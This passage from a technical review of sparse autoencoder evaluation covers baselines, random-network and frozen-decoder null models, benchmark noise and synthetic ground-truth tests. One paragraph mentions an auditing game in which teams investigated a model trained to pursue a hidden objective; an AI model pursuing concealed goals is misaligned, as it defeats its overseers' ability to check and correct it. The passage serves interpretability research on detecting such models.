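The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse (those with the highest L0).

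The descriptions may account for part of even this modest association. A wrong description lowers the interpretability score because it fails to predict when the latent fires. It also lowers the steering score because the judge checks for the wrong concept. The two scores would then be correlated even if more interpretable latents were no better for steering.

Wang and colleagues next looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the latents that caused large changes in either direction. Average steering scores roughly doubled. For Gemma-2-2B, the average rose from 0.133 to 0.328. Some of that gain may be due to chance, since they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Among the selected latents, the coefficient fell to 0.082, and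 its confidence interval included zero.

Someone choosing an SAE for steering should therefore give little weight to its interpretability score. But the study compares averages for whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable latents within one dictionary steer better than the rest.

### What strong baselines do and do not show

Samuel Marks, first author of the paper that introduced SHIFT, disagreed with the DeepMind team about how much to infer from results like these. In an exchange with team member Neel Nanda, Marks argued that probing experiments don't test whether an SAE has split activations into the right concepts, because even with a perfect dictionary, a probe limited to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary one. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts.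 If classifiers don't, he thinks the problem lies with interpretability more broadly.

Marks draws two possible lessons when a simple baseline matches an SAE. The task may have been easier than it looked, which would make the SAE's success less impressive. Or interpretability may help with fewer tasks than researchers thought, which would make the whole field less valuable.

How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. In one of Marks's examples, an auditing game, teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an SAE. Since this search doesn't look inside the model, Marks treats the result almost entirely as evidence about the value of interpretability in general. But when researchers examine a linear probe to find an unwanted cue in a dataset, they are arguably doing interpretability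 themselves. If so, a probe that does as well as an SAE weakens the case for SAEs in particular, not for interpretability in general. Using a probe only as a classifier doesn't count as interpretability in this sense.

Marks says the word-deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. But he still thinks SHIFT is one of the few methods that can address the problem of removing an unwanted cue when no labelled data separate it from the intended one. Another commenter doubts that this problem would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

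Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can detect it and SAEs can't. He had changed his mind because of many results together, including known faults such as absorption. He thought that if SAEs worked as well as people had hoped, good uses should be easier to find.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The reason the SAE lost matters a great deal when judging whether its latents match the model's features, but not when judging whether it is useful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of perfect dictionaries and 90% of poor ones would lose to a linear probe. Someone who initially thinks a dictionary is equally likely to be perfect or poor should, after seeing it lose, still think it is perfect with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%.

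### Finding concepts that nobody has named

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out that the main negative results come from probing and steering, where the researcher names the concept in advance. The baselines are strong on these tasks because it is easy to collect examples of a named concept or write a prompt about it. When the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, those baselines can't be used, but an SAE still provides a list of candidates.

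Their main evidence is a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses from text. One of its datasets consists of news headlines and how much engagement each received, and the aim is to find out what makes readers click. The method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, which are vectors that summarise their meaning.
2. Select the latents that best predict engagement.
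3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and raters found the results more helpful. It also did better than selecting entries of the embeddings directly, which is an especially useful comparison because only the SAE is removed. This is the best evidence from controlled comparisons for SAEs as a tool of discovery, although the study and the position paper share several authors.

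The method can also still work with faulty latents. Once a latent has led researchers to a hypothesis, they can label new headlines for the concept directly and check whether the concept predicts engagement. They no longer need the latent, so it does little harm if absorption made the latent miss a fifth of the relevant headlines. The same fault in a classifier would cause errors every time someone used the classifier.

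The check on new data is essential because a large dictionary offers many chances to find a pattern by accident. If a researcher tested 10,000 latents at the usual 5% significance level, and none were related to engagement, about 500 would still pass. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore both generates many hypotheses and formally tests them.

Success on a practical task is weak evidence for the other claims made for SAEs. For example, a latent can lead researchers to a good hypothesis about headlines without matching anything that a language model uses to predict text.

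Researchers have also used SAEs to find out how models behave. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of OLMo2, which showed that the larger one is better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another project examined the human judgements used to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses and marked down those that stressed environmental sustainability. These findings would have been hard to predict, but Peng and colleagues don't report how well simpler methods would have done.

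When researchers have compared SAEs with other methods for auditing datasets, the main advantage of SAEs has been convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find problems in two datasets. In a set of sentences labelled for grammar, one latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical. In a set of human and AI-written texts, latents showed that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. The researchers later found the same problems by examining ordinary logistic regression probes, although it had at first seemed that only SAEs could reveal them.

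Kantamneni and Engels say the work was much easier with SAEs, partly because public tools already display what each latent fires on. They also think their alternative could miss a dataset's second or third most important cue. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed their question mark problem using linear probes alone, although they might have found it by reading the data. Kantamneni and Engels suggest measuring this kind of advantage with a benchmark that gives people only a short time to investigate a model or dataset.

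## What do the scores look like when the model or the dictionary is random?

Comparing an SAE with a simpler tool tests whether the SAE is useful, but testing the other claims requires null models. Researchers have built two main kinds. In one, they train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the SAE to find. In the other, they use a trained network but hold part of the SAE at random values, which limits what the SAE can learn.

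### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- Trained: the finished model.
- Step 0: the model as it was before any training.
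- Re-randomised: every weight is a new random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights in the same matrix.
- Re-randomised except embeddings: the same, but with the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output left in place.
- Noise control: the trained model, but every token's input vector is fresh random noise, so the same word gets a different vector each time it appears.

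For each SAE, 100 latents were scored by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5. The average scores for the trained and randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped, and only the noise control was near 0.5. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues also give scores for individual latents, two from each layer they studied in Pythia-6.9B. The table summarises the eight from layers 0, 4, 8 and 12.

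| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Range of fuzzing scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.80–0.99 | 0.92 |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | 0.62–0.95 | 0.83 |
| Noise control | 0.46–0.57 | 0.51 |

With only eight latents in each row, the difference between 0.92 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks. Loss recovered can't be compared between the two, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes its loss. The results were much the same when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the dictionary size.

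### Why random networks give high scores

Many latents from the random networks fire on a single token. One in layer 16 fires on the word "record" and scores 0.97. Another, in layer 20, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. These names share only that token, and a random network has no other information about them.

A random layer can preserve this kind of information. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. The list could be as simple as a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token. If the next layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

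Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may still be able to find it.

Real layers are also nonlinear, and Heap and colleagues found that this may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. They made artificial data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and compared it with unstructured noise. At the same explained variance, SAE codes were much sparser for the sparse data than for the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a small random network, evidently because the network had made even the noise look somewhat sparse. They leave open whether adding or preserving sparse structure matters more in language models.

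The noise control has trained weights but receives no information about the text, and it scores at chance, so the judge doesn't give high scores to everything. The randomised networks do receive the text, and they score high even though their weights are untrained. So the fuzzing score depends on whether a latent's firing is consistently related to the text, which doesn't require training.

When an early version of the paper appeared in 2025, some interpretability researchers replied that the scoring procedure explains part of the result. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so a dictionary full of such latents will score well. The researchers expected latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say latents from trained networks are more complex and abstract, and they don't claim that SAEs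 learn no more from a trained network than from a random one.

Their examples suggest that a latent can score well even with a wrong description. In layer 12 of a randomised network, one latent fires on the fragment "unted", as in "haunted" and "headhunted". The explainer described it as firing on "ol", yet the latent scored 0.93. Perhaps the judge could tell which examples were right because the same fragment was highlighted repeatedly.

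### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues proposed a simple way to measure what fuzzing misses. For each latent, they took the texts on which it fires most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation across different tokens. The entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them.

In trained networks, entropy rises from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. It stays low in randomised networks, so the two differ mainly in later layers. Among the individual latents from Pythia-6.9B, entropy in layers 0 to 12 averaged 0.14 for the trained network and 0.16 for the randomised one. In layers 16 to 28 of the trained network, it averaged 0.52.

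High entropy alone does not distinguish the trained network, because the noise control's latents have high entropy too. They fire on all sorts of tokens with no pattern that anyone can describe. Only the trained network produced latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. For example, one in layer 20 fires on pieces of names such as Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, which a random network would have no basis for grouping together. Its entropy is 0.64 and its fuzzing score is 0.90.

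Fuzzing may therefore give lower scores to some of the latents that researchers most want to find. The trained network's sample latents averaged 0.92 in layers 0 to 12 but 0.79 in layers 16 to 28, where they were less tied to single tokens. The sample is small, but average scores also fell with depth in the Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Someone who picked a layer by its fuzzing score would tend to pick an early one.

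### The earlier result from a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023 from the one-layer model whose weights they shuffled. Besides the single-token latents, they found latents that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and they could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores also distinguished the trained one-layer model from the random one.

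The two results are compatible. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in small models, and the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied is smaller still. The choice of activations may also matter. Bricken and colleagues used the hidden values of a feed-forward layer, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream. The residual stream carries each token's vector forward to every later layer, so single-token latents should be easier to find there, whether or not the network is trained.

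Bricken and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on a random network. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it has no information about how later parts of the model use them. If a latent's effect on the output matches the texts on which it fires, the match must come from the model. They checked this by holding a latent at a high value while the model wrote text, and the text fitted the latent's interpretation. A latent for "record" in a random network would fail this test, because the network hasn't been trained to use it.

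### SAEs with frozen parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also ran the experiment with 3,200 known features, tested the second kind of null model. It trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared normal training with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when each latent should fire.
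- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change. The SAE learns the decoder directions and the threshold at which each latent fires.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The paper reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on all four of its measures. The baselines scored 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether edits can change one fact without changing others.

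The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline and the other three scores from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline achieved all four results.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
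| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Strict freezing greatly lowered two of these measures. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.57 or less, except in a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen encoder, which reached 0.61. Even the frozen decoder's 0.57 depended on some knowledge of the model, because the paper drew the decoder's random directions to vary in the same way as real activations. When it drew them evenly from all possible directions, explained variance was 0.43.

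The drop in RAVEL is larger than it looks, because an edit that does nothing useful already scores about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. All three used the same kind of trained mask to choose which latents to edit, so the mask may account for some of a fully trained SAE's score, but probably not most of it.

The paper also reports close matches on RAVEL at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, but we can learn little from them because the fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53, hardly better than a useless edit.

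The versions differ least on probing. Guessing scores 0.5, and the frozen encoder's 0.64 is about two thirds of the way from there to the fully trained SAE's score. The test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and the paper points out that in a dictionary that large, some latents will track a concept by chance. The gaps are wider when the test uses five latents instead of one, especially for the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.72 against the fully trained SAE's 0.85.

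For auto-interpretability, it matters which half of the SAE is random, because a description is about when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that. SAEs with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder can still learn an encoder, so their high scores don't show that random latents are interpretable. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test. Only about 30% of latents in the frozen-encoder SAE scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. On this comparison, auto-interpretability distinguishes a trained dictionary from a largely random one.

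The paper repeated most of its comparisons with three random seeds. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Three seeds are too few to detect a small difference reliably, so the remaining comparisons are not good evidence of equal performance.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The closest matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, so much depends on whether its directions are still effectively random. A direction d of length 1 that has moved as far as the rule allows can be written as

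d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is its random starting direction and u is a direction at right angles to r. The lengths add up correctly, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Nothing restricts u, so training can point it wherever it is most useful.

A component of 0.6 is large in Gemma-2-2B's activation space, which has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A latent that starts unrelated to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, almost 30 times the typical chance value. Among 73,728 latents, the one closest to a given feature will start with a cosine of about 0.09 to it and can reach about 0.67, just below the 0.7 threshold that several studies use to count two latents as the same.

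*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates a probability of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any soft-frozen latent can point exactly along a given feature. This does not rule out partial alignment. A latent with a cosine of 0.67 is a poor copy of the feature, but it is still substantially related to it.

The paper also reports results with stricter limits, which partly answer this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the free component shrinks to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and the score for probing with one latent fell to 0.64, but the RAVEL score was still 0.68. So an SAE whose directions are mostly random can do nearly as well on RAVEL as a normal one.

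Even a free component of 0.31 is about 15 times the typical chance alignment, though. When the paper removed it by completely freezing the same kind of random directions, RAVEL fell from 0.68 to 0.56 and explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43. The soft-frozen results are good evidence that high scores don't require latents that match features closely, but they are not evidence that random directions would do as well as learned ones.

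### The "lazy training" hypothesis

The soft-frozen design tests an idea about how SAEs learn. In lazy training, a large network fits its data through small changes to many weights, which stay close to their starting values. The paper suggests that SAEs may do something similar, combining many nearly random directions instead of finding the model's features.

The main evidence comes from early in training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosine similarities between its decoder directions and their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. The paper doesn't claim to have confirmed the mechanism.

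Lazy training would help explain why some of Ghosh and colleagues' matched latents had the same index in both SAEs, because latents that barely move during training stay closest to their counterparts.

Lazy training is harder to reconcile with the latents that reappear in runs with different seeds. Those runs start from unrelated random directions, so latents that stayed near their starting points would rarely match. Suppose two soft-frozen latents from separate runs moved towards the same feature until each had a cosine of 0.67 with it. If they had nothing else in common, their cosine with each other would be about 0.67², or 0.45, well below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Yet Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs shared 42% of their latents at that threshold. Many latents in those SAEs must have moved further than the soft-frozen rule allows. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, compared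 with 500 million in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, so lazy training may describe short runs better than long ones.

The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. It recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately. This matters because the frozen versions do badly on some measures and well on others.

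### Null models that do separate

A random network does much worse when the task requires something that only training could provide. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran about 910,000 CT and MRI images through the image models BiomedParse and DINOv3, and through a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on each model's outputs, then tested how well each SAE's latents could classify the anatomy in an image.

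| Image model | Explained variance of the SAEs | AUC, original outputs | AUC, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.89–0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.91 | 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.59–0.92 | not given | 0.61–0.65 |

Explained variance again did not distinguish the trained networks from the random one. Some SAEs for the random network reconstructed its outputs better than any DINOv3 SAE reconstructed DINOv3's. But on the anatomy task, the best SAE for the trained BiomedParse network scored 0.32 above guessing, compared with 0.15 for the best SAE for the random network.

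The results for images and text probably differ because of what the input already contains. The word "record" reaches a language model as a token with its own vector, so even a random network can pass it on. No single pixel or patch of a scan identifies a kidney, so a network has to combine many of them in the right way. The tests also differ, because fuzzing tests whether someone can describe whatever a latent does, while the anatomy task tests whether the latents distinguish the things on a list chosen in advance.

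The separation shows that the trained image models have learned something about anatomy and that the SAEs preserve much of it, but not that the SAEs divided it into the right parts. The models' original outputs classified anatomy better than the SAE latents did.

Wesp and colleagues also scored each latent by how consistently the same organs appear in the ten images that activate it most strongly. They averaged this score over the ten best latents in each SAE and concluded that the random network fell well below both trained ones. The gap is clear for DINOv3, whose SAEs scored 0.36 to 0.71, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for random weights. But the SAEs for BiomedParse, which has the same design as the random network, scored 0.04 to 0.39, so the worst of them did no better than those for random weights. Whether this score separates trained from random networks depends on the SAE's settings.

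Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of chess-playing models, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the input. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare.

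### Matching the null model to the claim

A null model tests a claim only if the claim is false for that model. The latent for "record" in a random network does have one meaning, so its high score is correct, but the latent doesn't reflect anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against using fuzzing scores to show that an SAE has found learned features, but it provides almost no evidence about whether latents have one meaning.

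Checking whether a score shows that a latent has only one meaning requires latents that are known to have several. An SAE with a frozen random encoder has some, because a random combination of a model's activations will often respond to unrelated things. It would be cleaner to merge two unrelated latents from a trained SAE and score them as one. If merged latents scored about as well as ordinary ones, a high score would not be evidence that a latent has a single meaning.

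The table pairs each claim with a suitable null model. It splits the recovery claim in two because a random network and a frozen decoder test different parts of it.

| Claim | Null model in which it is false | What a clear gap in scores would support |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | Merged latents, or an SAE with a frozen encoder | Latents respond to single concepts more than arbitrary combinations do |
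| Completeness | A dictionary from which researchers have removed known features | The score falls when features are missing |
| Recovery: the latents reflect learning | An SAE trained on a network with random weights | The latents depend on what the network learned and not only on its input |
| Recovery: the directions are the right ones | An SAE with a frozen decoder | Learned directions do better than random ones, though other learned directions might do as well |
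| Causal faithfulness | Edits of the same size along directions fitted to scrambled labels | The effect depends on the concept and not just on the size or place of the edit |
| Usefulness | The best simple method, given the same data | The SAE adds something to the task |

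## Can the benchmarks tell a better dictionary from a worse one?

Null models test whether a claim about SAEs is true. Most papers that introduce a new SAE design make the more modest claim that their design is better than an older one. A benchmark can support that claim even if its scores mean little on their own, as long as better dictionaries reliably score higher.

### Reconstruction and the other evaluations

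Karvonen and colleagues ran *SAEBench* on seven designs and found that better reconstruction at the same L0, the usual argument for a new design, didn't reliably mean better scores on the other evaluations.

Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction can mean rejecting the design that does best on most other tests. Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. Among dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 below 100, they came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered. But in the usual range of L0, from 40 to 200, they did best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

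Matryoshka's lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and its lead on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. The other newer designs were often hard to tell apart, and probing scores fell within a narrow range for every design.

Results can also depend on how well researchers train each design. In the first version of the suite, ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than the others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption. The researchers think the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

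### How much the scores vary by chance

Karvonen and colleagues designed their evaluations to be reproducible, but a test that gives the same score every time with one random seed may give a different score with another. The seed can affect which latents a test samples and how it trains its classifiers. Chanin, who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, measured this variation by running six of the evaluations five times each on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which has 65,000 latents. Any difference between runs was therefore noise.

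Suppose that a score has standard deviation s across runs. The difference between two such scores then has standard deviation s√2. For a difference to count as real at the 95% level, it normally has to exceed 1.96 times its standard deviation, but five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses the larger multiplier 2.78:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
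|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If a new SAE scores 0.75 on one-latent probing and an old one scores 0.72, each from a single run, the 0.03 lead doesn't show which is better, because the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported a gap of about 0.03 between a fully trained SAE and one with a frozen decoder, although it repeated most of its comparisons with three seeds. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score.

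Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin puts it at about 1.6s for three runs each and 1.0s for five, but the formula in the same paper gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. For one-latent probing, the formula's thresholds are 0.020 and 0.013, so a lead of 0.03 averaged over three runs of each SAE would count as real.

The thresholds are also specific to the SAE that Chanin measured. On a 16,000-latent SAE from the same release, one-latent probing had a standard deviation of only 0.004, so the threshold would be 0.016 and a lead of 0.03 from single runs would exceed it. Some of the difference in noise between the two SAEs may be chance, because with five runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Anyone comparing two SAEs closely should therefore measure the noise on both.

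The RAVEL score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the cause and isolation scores it averages had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If those two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. They must therefore move in opposite directions, so a run that changes the targeted fact more often also disturbs the other facts more. A single run gives a reliable average but much less reliable cause and isolation scores.

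Noise can't explain the large lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR. With 20 latents zeroed, as in *SAEBench*'s main results, Chanin's SAE scored 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a lead of about 12% would be enough to rule out noise.

### Scores that ignore the decoder

A score can be free of noise and still miss something important. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16,000-latent SAE among its latents. Each latent still fired on the same tokens, but it now added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. For comparison, Chanin tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0. The table gives averages over three runs of a slightly reduced version of the tests.

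| Evaluation | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the first three scores, because they depend only on when latents fire, so they can't detect an improvement in the decoder directions either. RAVEL and SCR fell sharply. RAVEL dropped well below the 0.5 that a useless edit usually gets, presumably because it feeds the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, and shuffling the decoder ruins that reconstruction. TPP's fall is less certain than it looks, because the original SAE's score varied by 0.029 between runs.

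The random SAE also shows how high the baseline is on some tests. It scored almost 0.75 on both kinds of probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Its auto-interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 a judge would usually get by always answering that the latent is silent.

### Scores during training

A good benchmark should usually give an SAE a higher score as training improves it. To test whether benchmarks do this, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, probing, auto-interpretability and RAVEL all improved.

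SCR and TPP sometimes fell during training. TPP rose with ten latents zeroed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, but fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more zeroed. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at the standard setting, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, and also with 20 latents zeroed, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used. A researcher relying on these scores could conclude that most of the training made the SAE worse.

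Chanin takes this as a clear sign that something is wrong with the metrics, but it isn't conclusive on its own. Training lowers the loss, and a lower loss can come with more absorption, so concepts might really become harder to remove cleanly. Deciding between the two explanations requires dictionaries of known quality.

For each metric, Chanin also divided the spread of the four SAEs' average scores by the size of the score's jumps between checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the jumps. The ratio was 14.2 for explained variance, 5.4–6.6 for sae-probes and 4.2 for one-latent probing, but only 1.8 for auto-interpretability. Auto-interpretability scores change little when the benchmark is rerun on the same SAE, but they barely separate even SAEs that differ greatly.

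### Similar designs and training seeds

Researchers usually compare designs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. The variants differed only in whether each training step used one, two, three or four nested dictionaries in addition to the full one. For 34 scores from the suite, Chanin calculated what share of the variation came from the choice of variant rather than from the seed or the checkpoint.

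In a simulation with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four measure reconstruction or the proportion of latents that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL.

RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. The simulation treated the noise at each checkpoint as independent, but a training seed can raise or lower the scores of all the checkpoints in a run together, which makes chance differences between variants more common than in the simulation. For RAVEL, the training seed accounted for 26% of the variation and the variant for 25%, and different seeds gave only weakly similar rankings of the variants. The seed mattered much less for the other six scores.

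One-latent probing did far worse. The variant accounted for 5% of the variation in its scores and the training seed for 71%, and a different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds. Separate training runs produce partly different latents, so running the evaluation again on the same SAEs wouldn't solve this problem. A researcher has to train each design several times to learn whether the design is better, and not just one copy of it.

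Even the scores that separate the variants can rank different ones first. In all three seeds, explained variance was highest for the variant with one extra nested dictionary, while the sae-probes score with five latents was highest for the variant with two. Across the more informative scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

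### SynthSAEBench

The tests so far show whether scores are stable and whether they distinguish between SAEs, but not whether the higher-scoring SAE is better. Checking that requires data whose true features are known, which *SynthSAEBench* provides. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. For example, "dog" and "bird" could both be children of "animal", but only one could be active at a time. Features are also correlated in other ways, and they range from very common to rare. About 34 features are active at once.

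Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of features in a model. They compare each SAE with the truth in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs decoder directions with true feature directions one to one and averages the cosines. It measures whether the SAE has the right directions.
- F1 scores each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. It measures whether latents fire at the right times.

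Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, despite reconstructing relatively poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on the activations averaged 0.974. This supports *SAEBench*'s finding about Matryoshka SAEs, although the artificial features have the kind of hierarchy these SAEs are designed to handle. The comparison also left out plain TopK SAEs, which came closest to the ground truth in the runs reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

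Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but matched the features less well. The overlap between directions evidently gave them more ways to reconstruct an activation from the wrong latents.

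### Testing the benchmarks against the truth

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, in five designs and at seven levels of L0, and built artificial versions of probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. The table shows how well each benchmark's ranking of the SAEs matches their true ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

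| Benchmark | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for one feature, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for a combination of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

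Probing scores track SAE quality reasonably well, at least as measured by MCC, but they stop distinguishing SAEs that are still far from perfect. With 16 latents, probes detected single features with over 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP doesn't correlate with MCC at its standard setting, and SAEs with a higher F1 tended to score lower on TPP. The correlation with MCC rose to +0.42 when Chanin ran TPP on features that the SAEs had no room to learn, where there should have been none.

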